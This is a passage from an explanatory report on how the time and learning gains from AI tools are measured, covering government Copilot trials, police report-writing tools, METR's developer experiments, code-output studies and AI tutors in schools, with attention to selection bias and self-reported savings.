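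The 26-minute figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Users chose a range for their average daily time saving, and the analysts took the middle of each range, counting the highest as 60 minutes. There was no comparison group, so users had to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

The lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so users could not report that Copilot had wasted their time. The answers can therefore show a saving that doesn't exist, even when users make honest mistakes in both directions. Suppose Copilot makes no difference to anyone's speed, but half of its users think it saves them 20 minutes a day and the other half think it loses them 20 minutes. The second group can only choose the lowest option, which counts as a saving of about 2.5 minutes. The average reported saving is then about 11 minutes a day.

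Only 7,115 users, or 36%, answered the survey. Just 2% said they had not used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. These measures cover different periods, but they suggest that keen users were more likely to reply. If everyone who did not reply saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. The true average could be well above that, but it cannot be worked out from the survey.

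### Random licences without a comparison

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, published its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, balanced by grade and part of the department, so that the users would be more representative of its workforce.

The random draw also created a comparison group of staff who could have been drawn but were not. Any later difference between them and the 300 or so who were drawn would have been due to getting a licence and to chance. The department could have sent both groups the same survey about their workload, or counted the briefings and letters they finished. It would have had to include people who were drawn but never used Copilot, because leaving them out would have reintroduced selection bias. The result would have shown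 what a licence does for ordinary staff, which a department needs to know before buying licences for everyone.

This comparison would have been large enough to test a saving of 26 minutes a day. Suppose the time that staff spend on email and documents has a standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies from person to person) of 60 minutes a day. If the department compared 300 people who were drawn with 1,000 who were not, the standard error would be

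60 × √(1/300 + 1/1,000) ≈ 4 minutes

Multiplying by 2.8, as in the earlier sample-size formula, gives about 11 minutes as the smallest saving the study could detect with 80% power.

Instead, the department used what it called an "evidence-without-a-counterfactual" design. It asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 32% returned one that it could analyse. Only about 54 of the 300 diaries (18%) came from people given licences at random. Roughly one in six of that group took part, compared with about one in three volunteers. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, but the random group's diaries were few and probably came from its more interested members.

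For each task, users recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts then sensibly counted the time spent as a loss if the user had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. For example, half an hour spent making an image that the user would otherwise have done without became a loss of half an hour, however long the user thought it would have taken by hand. With this correction, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and image generation went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5. The correction may be too harsh, since an extra piece of work can be useful. But it shows how much of an apparent saving can come from work that nobody would have done without the tool.

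Multiplying the corrected averages by the number of tasks gives a saving of about two hours a week, or 24 minutes a day, for each person who kept a diary. That is close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government trial, but the agreement is not very reassuring because both figures depend on the same kind of guess.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it.

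| Observed task (Department for Business and Trade) | Average time with Copilot | Average time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |

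In the diaries, Copilot saved time on data analysis, but in the observed sessions, people using it took longer and made more mistakes. It saved about 12 minutes per email in the diaries and 13 seconds in the sessions. The department concluded that the sessions showed similar trends to the diaries and that bias had only a small effect on the time savings, but the differences seem too large for that. The sessions would have been a good experiment with 100 people. However, each average comes from only two or three, so one person who is good at Excel could have changed the result.

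### What nineteen minutes means

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a comparison group. The department surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot licences and 2,535 without, choosing the second group to have a similar mix of grades and business areas. It asked both groups how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, so nobody had to guess how long the work would have taken without Copilot. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the department estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

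The 19 minutes is an average across the eight tasks, not the total saved in a day. The estimates range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching, and they add up to 155 minutes, so someone who did all eight tasks every day would save more than two and a half hours. But when the department asked users directly, only 30% said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. These results are hard to reconcile, which suggests that something besides Copilot accounts for part of the difference between the groups.

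One possible source of bias is the way the department handed out licences. Staff got them on a first-come, first-served basis, often with a manager's approval or a colleague's nomination, and those who got one were much keener on AI than those who did not. This could make the survey either understate or overstate the time saved. Suppose people without Copilot spend 40 minutes a day on email and people with it spend 30, so the survey shows a difference of 10 minutes. If the users are perfectionists who would otherwise have spent 50 minutes, Copilot actually saves them 20. If they are quick workers who would otherwise have spent 32, it saves them two.

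The analysts tried to correct for this. The estimate was 10 minutes before any adjustment, and adjusting for grade, age, job and other characteristics raised it only to 11. Also adjusting for people's interest in AI raised it to 19. The department says this is because people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, like the perfectionists in the example. That is plausible, but more than 40% of the final figure depends on a measure of keenness.

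The department had collected no data before the trial, so it asked users in February 2025 how interested they had been when they first heard about Copilot. People who had come to like it may have remembered being keener than they were. The analysis would then have overestimated how long they would have spent on these tasks without Copilot, which would inflate the saving. A survey before the trial would have avoided this problem. It would also have shown whether the users were perfectionists or quick workers, and the department could have compared how much each group's times changed.

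The times are also the staff's own estimates. In the February survey, 77% of users said they were extremely interested in keeping their licences after the end of March. That gives them a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to report that their work goes quickly. People without a licence have no such reason, so the errors in the two groups may not cancel out. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to reply, since 48% of users answered the survey, compared with 27% of the comparison group.

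After adjustment, users also rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. Asking people is the right way to measure satisfaction, and making a job less tedious has value even if it saves no time. But without a baseline, it is unclear whether the users were already happier at work.

### A police trial that timed the reports

Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, uses the sound from an officer's camera to draft the written account in a crime report. The officer corrects the draft, adds to it and signs it off. A sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, whose department had been testing the tool, told Police Magazine, "we have seen an 82% decrease in time spent writing reports." Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, told Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that he suspected the number was "flimsy" because it came from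 officers' own estimates.

In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) describe a randomised trial of Draft One in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use it and 43 to write reports as usual. They used the department's records system to measure the time between an officer opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

In the researchers' planned analysis, reports took about 30 minutes less with AI, but the result was too uncertain to mean much. Some reports had stayed open for a very long time, probably because officers left them to answer other calls. As a result, durations varied about 11 times as much as the researchers had assumed when they calculated how many reports they needed. They repeated the analysis in ways that gave less weight to very long durations. The intervals below are calculated from their published standard errors.

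| Analysis (Adams and colleagues) | Difference with AI | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, as planned | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 minutes |
| All reports, on a logarithmic scale | −2% | −20% to +20% |
| Without the longest 5% | +3 minutes | −4 to +10 minutes |
| Reports under four hours | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 minutes |
| Reports under one hour | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 minutes |

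A saving of 82% is far outside the range consistent with these results. A small saving is still possible, perhaps four minutes on a typical 47-minute report. Leaving out the longest reports could hide a benefit if AI helps most with those, but the logarithmic analysis included them and also showed almost no difference. A difference-in-differences analysis of 6,084 reports written over a year also showed no significant effect. The trial covered only one department. Its officers had learned to use the tool from a 17-minute video and might have become faster with practice.

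Adams and colleagues point out that the written account is only part of a police report. Officers also fill in an entry for every victim, witness and suspect and for each piece of evidence, and many already use templates for common offences. The overall saving is therefore

share of report time spent on the account × share of that time saved

If the account takes 40% of the time and Draft One halves that, including the time spent checking, it saves 20% overall. A tool that helps only with the account could save 82% overall only if the account took at least 82% of the time, even if checking took none.

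The police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. According to EFF, an American digital-rights group that is critical of the technology, the deputy chief said the department had hoped to save significant time but did not. Officers had to check the drafts, which used up some of the time saved, and add anything they had seen but not said aloud. EFF gives no figures, so this is weaker evidence than the Manchester trial. But the department did check whether the tool achieved its main purpose, and acted on the result.

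Better reports might justify the tool even if it saves no time. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI-written police reports, describes a study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with AI. The officers could not tell which were which, and their ratings showed no reliable difference in overall quality. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (p = 0.038), but they rated five qualities, and if those ratings were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about one time in six. The study doesn't support the claim that AI made the reports better, nor does it show that AI made them worse.

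### Why people misjudge the time they save

In a follow-up survey of the Manchester officers, 48% of those who had used Draft One reported saving time (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Writing at the speed of hype*). Some may have been right, since an average time saving of zero is consistent with some officers becoming faster and others slower. But officers who had not used the tool held similar views about its speed, which suggests that opinions depended more on expectations than on experience.

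Adams attributes the officers' belief to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits what one already believes. In the RTI International podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), he warns police chiefs that staff may love a tool and say it saves time even when the recorded times show no saving. Supervisors are not a reliable check either, because those in Manchester also thought officers were writing reports more efficiently.

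The time these tools save is also easier to notice than the time they take up. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes how Draft One took eight seconds to produce a report that would normally take an Oklahoma City sergeant 30 to 45 minutes. A saving that large is easy to remember. The time spent rewording requests, checking names and correcting mistakes comes in small pieces, and much of it feels like ordinary work.

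People may also confuse effort with time. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions said Copilot made their work less mentally tiring, and an hour of easy work can feel shorter than an hour of hard work. The ACLU's writer suggests that using a new tool is more interesting than writing from scratch, so time seems to pass faster. Software developers have similarly misjudged their speed with AI.

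### Office trials with random licences

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a large randomised trial of Copilot run by Microsoft. The trial took place at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024 and followed more than 7,000 workers for six months. Microsoft's office software recorded how long they spent on email and in meetings, and how long they took to finish documents, so the trial did not rely on users' estimates.

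Workers given access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week (about 16 minutes a day) on email than those without access. This average includes people who hardly used it. For workers who used it in more than half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. They also finished documents somewhat faster, but time spent in meetings did not change significantly.

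*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers 6,000 workers at 56 companies in the same experiment, reports a smaller saving of half an hour a week on reading email, and found that workers finished documents 12% faster. Microsoft has an interest in good results, but random assignment and automatic records make these figures more credible than the British surveys. They are good evidence that Copilot can reduce the time people spend on some tasks, but they do not show that workers saved time overall, because time spent writing requests to a chatbot may not count as time spent on email.

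Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has since published a trial of 3,000 Copilot licences given out at random. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, participants reported saving about 60 minutes a week, after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey. That is 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure. The trial shows how much the estimate can change when it includes people who did not volunteer and allows for those who don't reply. But the savings were self-reported, so HMRC, like the Department for Business and Trade, does not seem to have used the random allocation to estimate what would have happened without Copilot.

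Most of these results describe tools from 2024 or earlier. The models have improved greatly since then, so today's assistants may save much more time. But users' guesses about how long their work would take without an assistant are no more reliable than before, and may get worse as people forget what the work used to be like.

Purchases have grown much faster than the evidence. Microsoft reports that nine of the 12 bodies in the cross-government trial kept their licences. HMRC was buying 32,000 licences, rising to 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot projected savings of two million hours a year (Horton, 2025, *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*). In June 2026 NHS England began giving Copilot to 505,000 staff, after a trial with 30,000 people put the saving at 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*).

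If all 505,000 people saved 43 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the health service would gain the equivalent of about 48,000 full-time staff. That gain should be large enough to notice, for example in more appointments, shorter waits or less overtime.

### From minutes to output

Even when staff do save time, output may not increase. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who saved time said they spent it on other work, and about 60% used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used it for training or a lunchtime walk. All of these uses can be worthwhile, but they affect a department's output differently, and neither department measured those effects. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that it could not identify how people spent the time they saved.

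The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. This is only weak evidence that productivity did not rise, because the department spoke to six such colleagues and says that productivity gains were not a key aim of the evaluation.

In many offices, somebody else's time limits the output. Suppose ten officials draft letters and one lawyer approves them, at a rate of 40 a day. If Copilot cuts the drafting time from 30 minutes to 20, the officials can draft 50% more letters in the same time, but the office will still send out 40 a day. It will gain from Copilot only if it finds the officials other useful work, reduces their number or speeds up approval. The Microsoft trial fits this pattern, since people spent less time on tasks they could change alone but no less time in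 meetings, which depend on other people.

Faster writing can also create work for others. In the Microsoft trial, workers with Copilot created slightly more Word documents and read their colleagues' documents more often. Suppose an official saves ten minutes by having Copilot write a longer briefing, and five colleagues each spend three extra minutes reading it. The department loses five minutes overall, but a survey of the official alone would record a ten-minute saving.

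The Department for Work and Pensions limited its trial to headquarters staff, whose work, such as policy advice, is hard to count. It gave no licences to frontline employees, such as those in Jobcentres, whose output is easier to count. A better trial could draw lots to decide which teams processing benefit claims get an assistant first. After six months, the department could compare how many claims each team had completed, how long claimants had waited and how many decisions later needed correcting.

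## Software developers who will not work without AI

A trial that randomly assigns access to an AI tool needs people who are willing to work without it. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran such a trial with software developers in early 2025. When METR began a second trial that August, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

### Sixteen developers, 246 tasks

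*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

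The developers described each task before the coin flip for a good reason. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and both can rise without anyone getting more done. AI may write longer code than a person would, and a developer can split one job into three. METR instead measured how long it took to finish work that the developer had already defined:

effect = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden − 1

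The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the trial's design, had predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers' estimate after the trial was wrong by 39 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust the self-reported savings in offices too.

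The slowdown finding is now out of date, because AI companies have since replaced the models that the developers used with far more capable ones. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that most of them had never tried before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people on the same projects.

### The comparison group disappears

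The second experiment used the same design with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on a wider range of projects. The 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories (a repository holds the code of one project). METR published the results in February 2026 in Becker, Rush and colleagues' *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and explained there why it did not trust them.

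| METR's two experiments | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. The estimates suggest AI had begun to save time, but METR called them only very weak evidence of how much. During 2025 many developers took up agents, AI tools that carry out a whole coding task with little supervision. More developers then declined to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

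In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 1.8 hours and the other three to half an hour. All ten would take 20 hours without AI and 14.1 hours with it, a saving of about 30%. But the developer is unwilling to do the last three without AI and submits only the first seven to the trial. Those take 14 hours without AI and 12.6 with it, so the trial finds a saving of 10%. Assigning tasks to AI or no AI by a fair coin flip can't correct this, because the developer removed the three tasks before any coin was flipped.

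The study will underestimate how much AI helps if the developers who gain most from it refuse to take part. Some developers who did take part also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look quicker than it is.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the time saved. That assumes developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial showed how badly they can misjudge its effect. But a developer who overestimates the saving by the same amount on every task will still hold back the tasks where AI saves the most time, so METR is probably right that its estimates are too low.

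The lower pay may have led developers to withhold more tasks. A developer might accept a tedious day of coding by hand for $150 an hour and refuse it for $50. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes people withheld tasks mainly because they expected more of AI. But it lowered the pay while the tools were improving, so it can't cleanly separate the two causes.

Agents also make work hard to time. Suppose a developer starts three agents on three tasks and checks on all of them over the next hour. If the developer records an hour for each task, the total is three hours when only one has passed. Recording 20 minutes for each gives the right total, but it is a guess about how the developer divided their attention.

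METR repeated its study with more developers and over three times as many tasks, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that METR could not do so because developers refused to take part. A larger sample would have narrowed the intervals without removing the bias.

### Substitutes for people without AI

METR listed six other ways to study the question. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to let a coin flip decide whether they use AI on each task, but they would cost more and cover less of a developer's ordinary work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but those keen on AI would be even less likely to join, and the trial would have less statistical power.

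If METR set everyone the same task, developers couldn't choose which tasks to submit, but METR would learn less about how AI affects work on projects they know well. Records of everyday coding cover far more people but bring back selection bias, because people choose when and how much to use AI. Questionnaires are cheap but rely on developers' estimates of how much AI helps them, and such estimates were wrong in the first trial. Tests of agents working alone don't need a human comparison group, but what an agent can do alone may differ from what a developer gains by using it.

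METR has tried several of these. In a research note from February 2026, it used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff. Compared with the time the staff had spent, the estimates implied that AI made the work between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The note's author considers this a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. Epoch AI, a research group, has since applied a version of this method to 7,524 changes to the code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. In both cases, an AI model estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and nobody did the work by hand to check the estimate.

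In a May 2026 survey, METR asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. The distinction matters because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which inflates the apparent time saving, as it did in the civil service diaries. The median worker reported working three times as fast, while the median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied.

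METR is also sceptical of other people's surveys. In a review published the same month, it found that a staff survey in a risk report by the AI company Anthropic provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because such questions are so hard to answer accurately.

In November 2026 METR published a pilot that brought back random assignment by giving everyone AI. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. They used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody has to work without AI in this design, so people have less reason to stay away. But the gain from having Fable 5 instead of no AI would be

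speed-up over no AI = 1.8 × speed-up from Opus 4.6 over no AI

and the pilot did not measure the last term. As older models replace unaided people in the comparison group, trials can show how much each model improves on the last but not what AI contributes in total.

A company's own past can also serve as the comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the test scores. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

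That attribution rests on judgement, since there is no comparable company working without AI to measure Anthropic against. Outsiders also can't examine most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which it said it needed to keep from competitors.

### More code, and a little more software

Companies often track how much AI their developers use, which is a poor measure of what they produce. The Next Web reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees ran agents excessively to climb it. Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, and its chief operating officer said the spending had not led to a measurable increase in projects or productivity.

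Counting finished changes to the code is better. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, which the company merges after approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

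That is a before-and-after comparison, so He and colleagues also made a difference-in-differences estimate, using co-workers in the same months as the comparison group. Comparing users directly with non-users would have given a biased result, because early adopters were unusually productive even before they had the tools. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026.

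Even this depends on a shrinking comparison group, because 451 of the 564 developers in the analysis adopted AI at some point. The calendar-adjusted increase averaged about 22% over the months in which developers used AI. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the effect because they attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to the calendar instead of AI. That is plausible but hard to check when so few developers still work without AI.

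The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But people reviewed only 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review increased to compensate. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. They also could not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

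Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect closer to the user, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They estimated the combined effect of adopting software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output (Demirer and colleagues) | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
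|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A company that measured lines of code would report a 17-fold gain, while one that measured releases would report 30%. Neither figure measures the value of the work, since one release may contain much more than another. The researchers also found that in four app marketplaces, the number of new apps had grown but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

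These results also bear on claims based on the volume of code. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a personal note, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that if each line of code was as good and as concise as before, researchers' output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree. On GitHub, lines of code grew about six times as much as commits, so the assumption that code stayed as concise looks doubtful.

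Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the stages that people still have to do, such as review, which limit output much as the lawyer did in the letter-drafting example. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one could not replace the other at all. If both inputs start at 1 and carry equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), then

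output = [½ × (input from AI)⁻³ + ½ × (human effort)⁻³]^(−1/3)

If AI input rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI input would raise output by no more than 26%.

Many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. To find people without AI, Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. They could do this because GitHub already had the records, just as the company that He and colleagues studied had kept its pull requests from before the target.

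Using a comparison group from a year earlier will not work for long. A Google report put the use of AI coding tools at 90% in 2025, so for a study in late 2026, that group would consist mostly of AI users. An employer has to record its baseline before using a tool becomes normal. Old pull requests stay in the logs, but there is no record of how many hours a task took by hand unless somebody timed it while people were still willing to work that way.

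## AI tutors in schools

An AI tutor gives a student hints, explanations and feedback, usually in a chat window. Schools can still find a comparison group more easily than software companies can, because a class without the tutor carries on with its usual lessons. But few studies of AI in education measure how much more students learn with it.

Stanford University researchers keep a repository of papers on AI in education. In March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 of them and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 measured the effect of AI on students in American schools. A November update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues raised the total to 52, out of 1,686 papers. Five of the new studies covered students in American schools, but most of the new research took place in universities and colleges. The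 update found no evidence on whether gains in learning last. The researchers may have missed some good studies, because they relied mainly on preprints and used a language model for the first round of screening.

Schools mostly have figures on how much students use AI tutors. *What a Year of Generative AI in Real Classrooms Is Teaching Us* (Bronson, 2026) describes ten school projects paid for by Accelerate, an American non-profit that funds education research. In one North Carolina district, 98.5% of eligible students registered for an AI reading tool and 28% used it. In a Georgia district, 52% used the same tool. AI platforms record use in detail, but districts often keep those records apart from students' results, so they can't easily check whether even the heaviest users are improving.

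Schools also hear how much people like a tool. Goblins, which makes an AI maths tutor, says on its website that an Arizona district gave the product to five teachers and "were just blown away". But how much people like a tool is a poor guide to how much they learn from it. Walker and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 344 English students aged 14 and 15 studied two texts. Those who took notes understood and remembered more than those who used only a chatbot, but the students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a government-backed pilot in England found most companies' claims about their educational technology "impossible to substantiate".

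### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a non-profit that provides online lessons and exercises. It asks guiding questions and is set up to withhold answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year test of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The schools already ran daily small-group sessions for students who were behind in maths. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the schools, other maths software.

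Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. That came to about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, or 0.08 in the second year. A gain of 0.08 would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The researchers measured the gains with a test the district already gave every student three times a year.

The result is fairly uncertain. The estimate for the first year was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, and under one of the stricter methods the per-term gain just misses statistical significance (p = 0.051). Khan Academy also uses scores on the same test to choose each student's exercises, so the practice may have prepared students unusually well for it. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which is not used to choose exercises.

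The AI tutor may have contributed little to the gain. Students practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, but in the second year the median student sent Khanmigo a message on only a third of practice days. In exercise sessions where students made a mistake, the median student messaged it in only 17% of sessions. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

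The gain, 0.0072 standard deviations per hour on the platform, was also about what would be expected from practice alone. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor estimated gains of 0.0047 per hour on average and 0.0086 in classrooms where students mastered skills most efficiently. Chalkbeat reports that Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, has called the tutor a "non-event" for most students.

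Isolating the AI's effect requires a comparison group that does the same exercises with the tutor switched off. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a companion experiment in the same district, made that comparison with more than 6,000 students on a different maths platform. Students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. Walker and colleagues report that these students did no better overall on a test a week later, though the AI improved answers on one practised item when students had to master each skill before moving on.

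### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

Oreopoulos and Low also give a larger figure for Khanmigo, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. It comes from the same second-year data as the 0.08. The smaller figure is the average effect on everyone whom the researchers assigned to the programme, including those who later stopped taking part. The larger one is an estimate for those who took part. If the offer of a tool has no effect on people who don't use it, then

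effect of the offer = share who use it × effect of use

and dividing by the share gives the effect of use. In the second year, students assigned to the programme spent about 61% of their terms in the remedial sessions. The unrounded effect of the offer was 0.084, and 0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14.

"Use" here means attending sessions that included Khan Academy and Khanmigo. A student who attended every session but never wrote to Khanmigo counts as a full user, so the 0.14 figure does not measure the effect of talking to an AI tutor. If students who left the sessions kept some of the benefit, the figure is also an upper limit, because the calculation attributes the whole gain to those who stayed.

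A school that pays for licences can give students access to an AI tutor but can't guarantee that they will use it, so the benefit it gets is the average effect across all students offered the tutor. Suppose one tutor raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations among the 10% of students who use it, and another by 0.10 among the 60% who use it. The first vendor can advertise an effect three times as large, but the average gain across all students would be 0.03 with the first tutor and 0.06 with the second.

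The effect of use can still help schools plan. In Tennessee, students usually left the sessions because their maths had improved, and the district could have given their places to others. For a district that keeps every place filled, 0.14 may be a better estimate of the effect of each place over a year. A licence cost about $15 per student, so even the smaller effect may be good value. But the district already had staff and time set aside for the sessions, and a school without these would pay far more.

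Neither figure comes from comparing students who used the tool with those who did not. Vendors and researchers often make that comparison, which brings back selection bias. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins among 6,000 students in Deer Valley, Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week on it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay warns that the heavier users may have been more motivated. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial.

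Even a company with a randomised trial can mix randomised and non-randomised comparisons. Eedi, a British maths platform, took part in an independent trial with 2,901 students. Eedi (2025) announced gains of "two to four months" of additional progress. Two months was the average difference between students with Eedi and those with other platforms. The four-month figure applied only to students who used Eedi for 10 to 15 minutes a week, a group that was not randomly selected.

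### A reading tutor that many students never opened

Offering an AI tutor will have almost no effect if hardly anyone uses it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 young children in two American school districts. One group used the tutor alone. The other used it in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged the children but did not teach reading. The helpers were after-school programme staff in one district and older students in the other.

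Children were meant to use the tutor for at least two half-hour sessions a week. Of those given the tutor without a human helper, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. Human helpers raised average use by about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second, but reading scores did not improve.

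Both groups had the AI tutor, so the trials measured the effect of adding a helper, not of the tutor itself. But a few minutes of use a week is unlikely to have much effect. Children who used the tutor on their own tended to be better readers already and were less likely to receive special education, so comparing them with non-users would overstate the tutor's effect.

### Trials run by the makers of AI tutors

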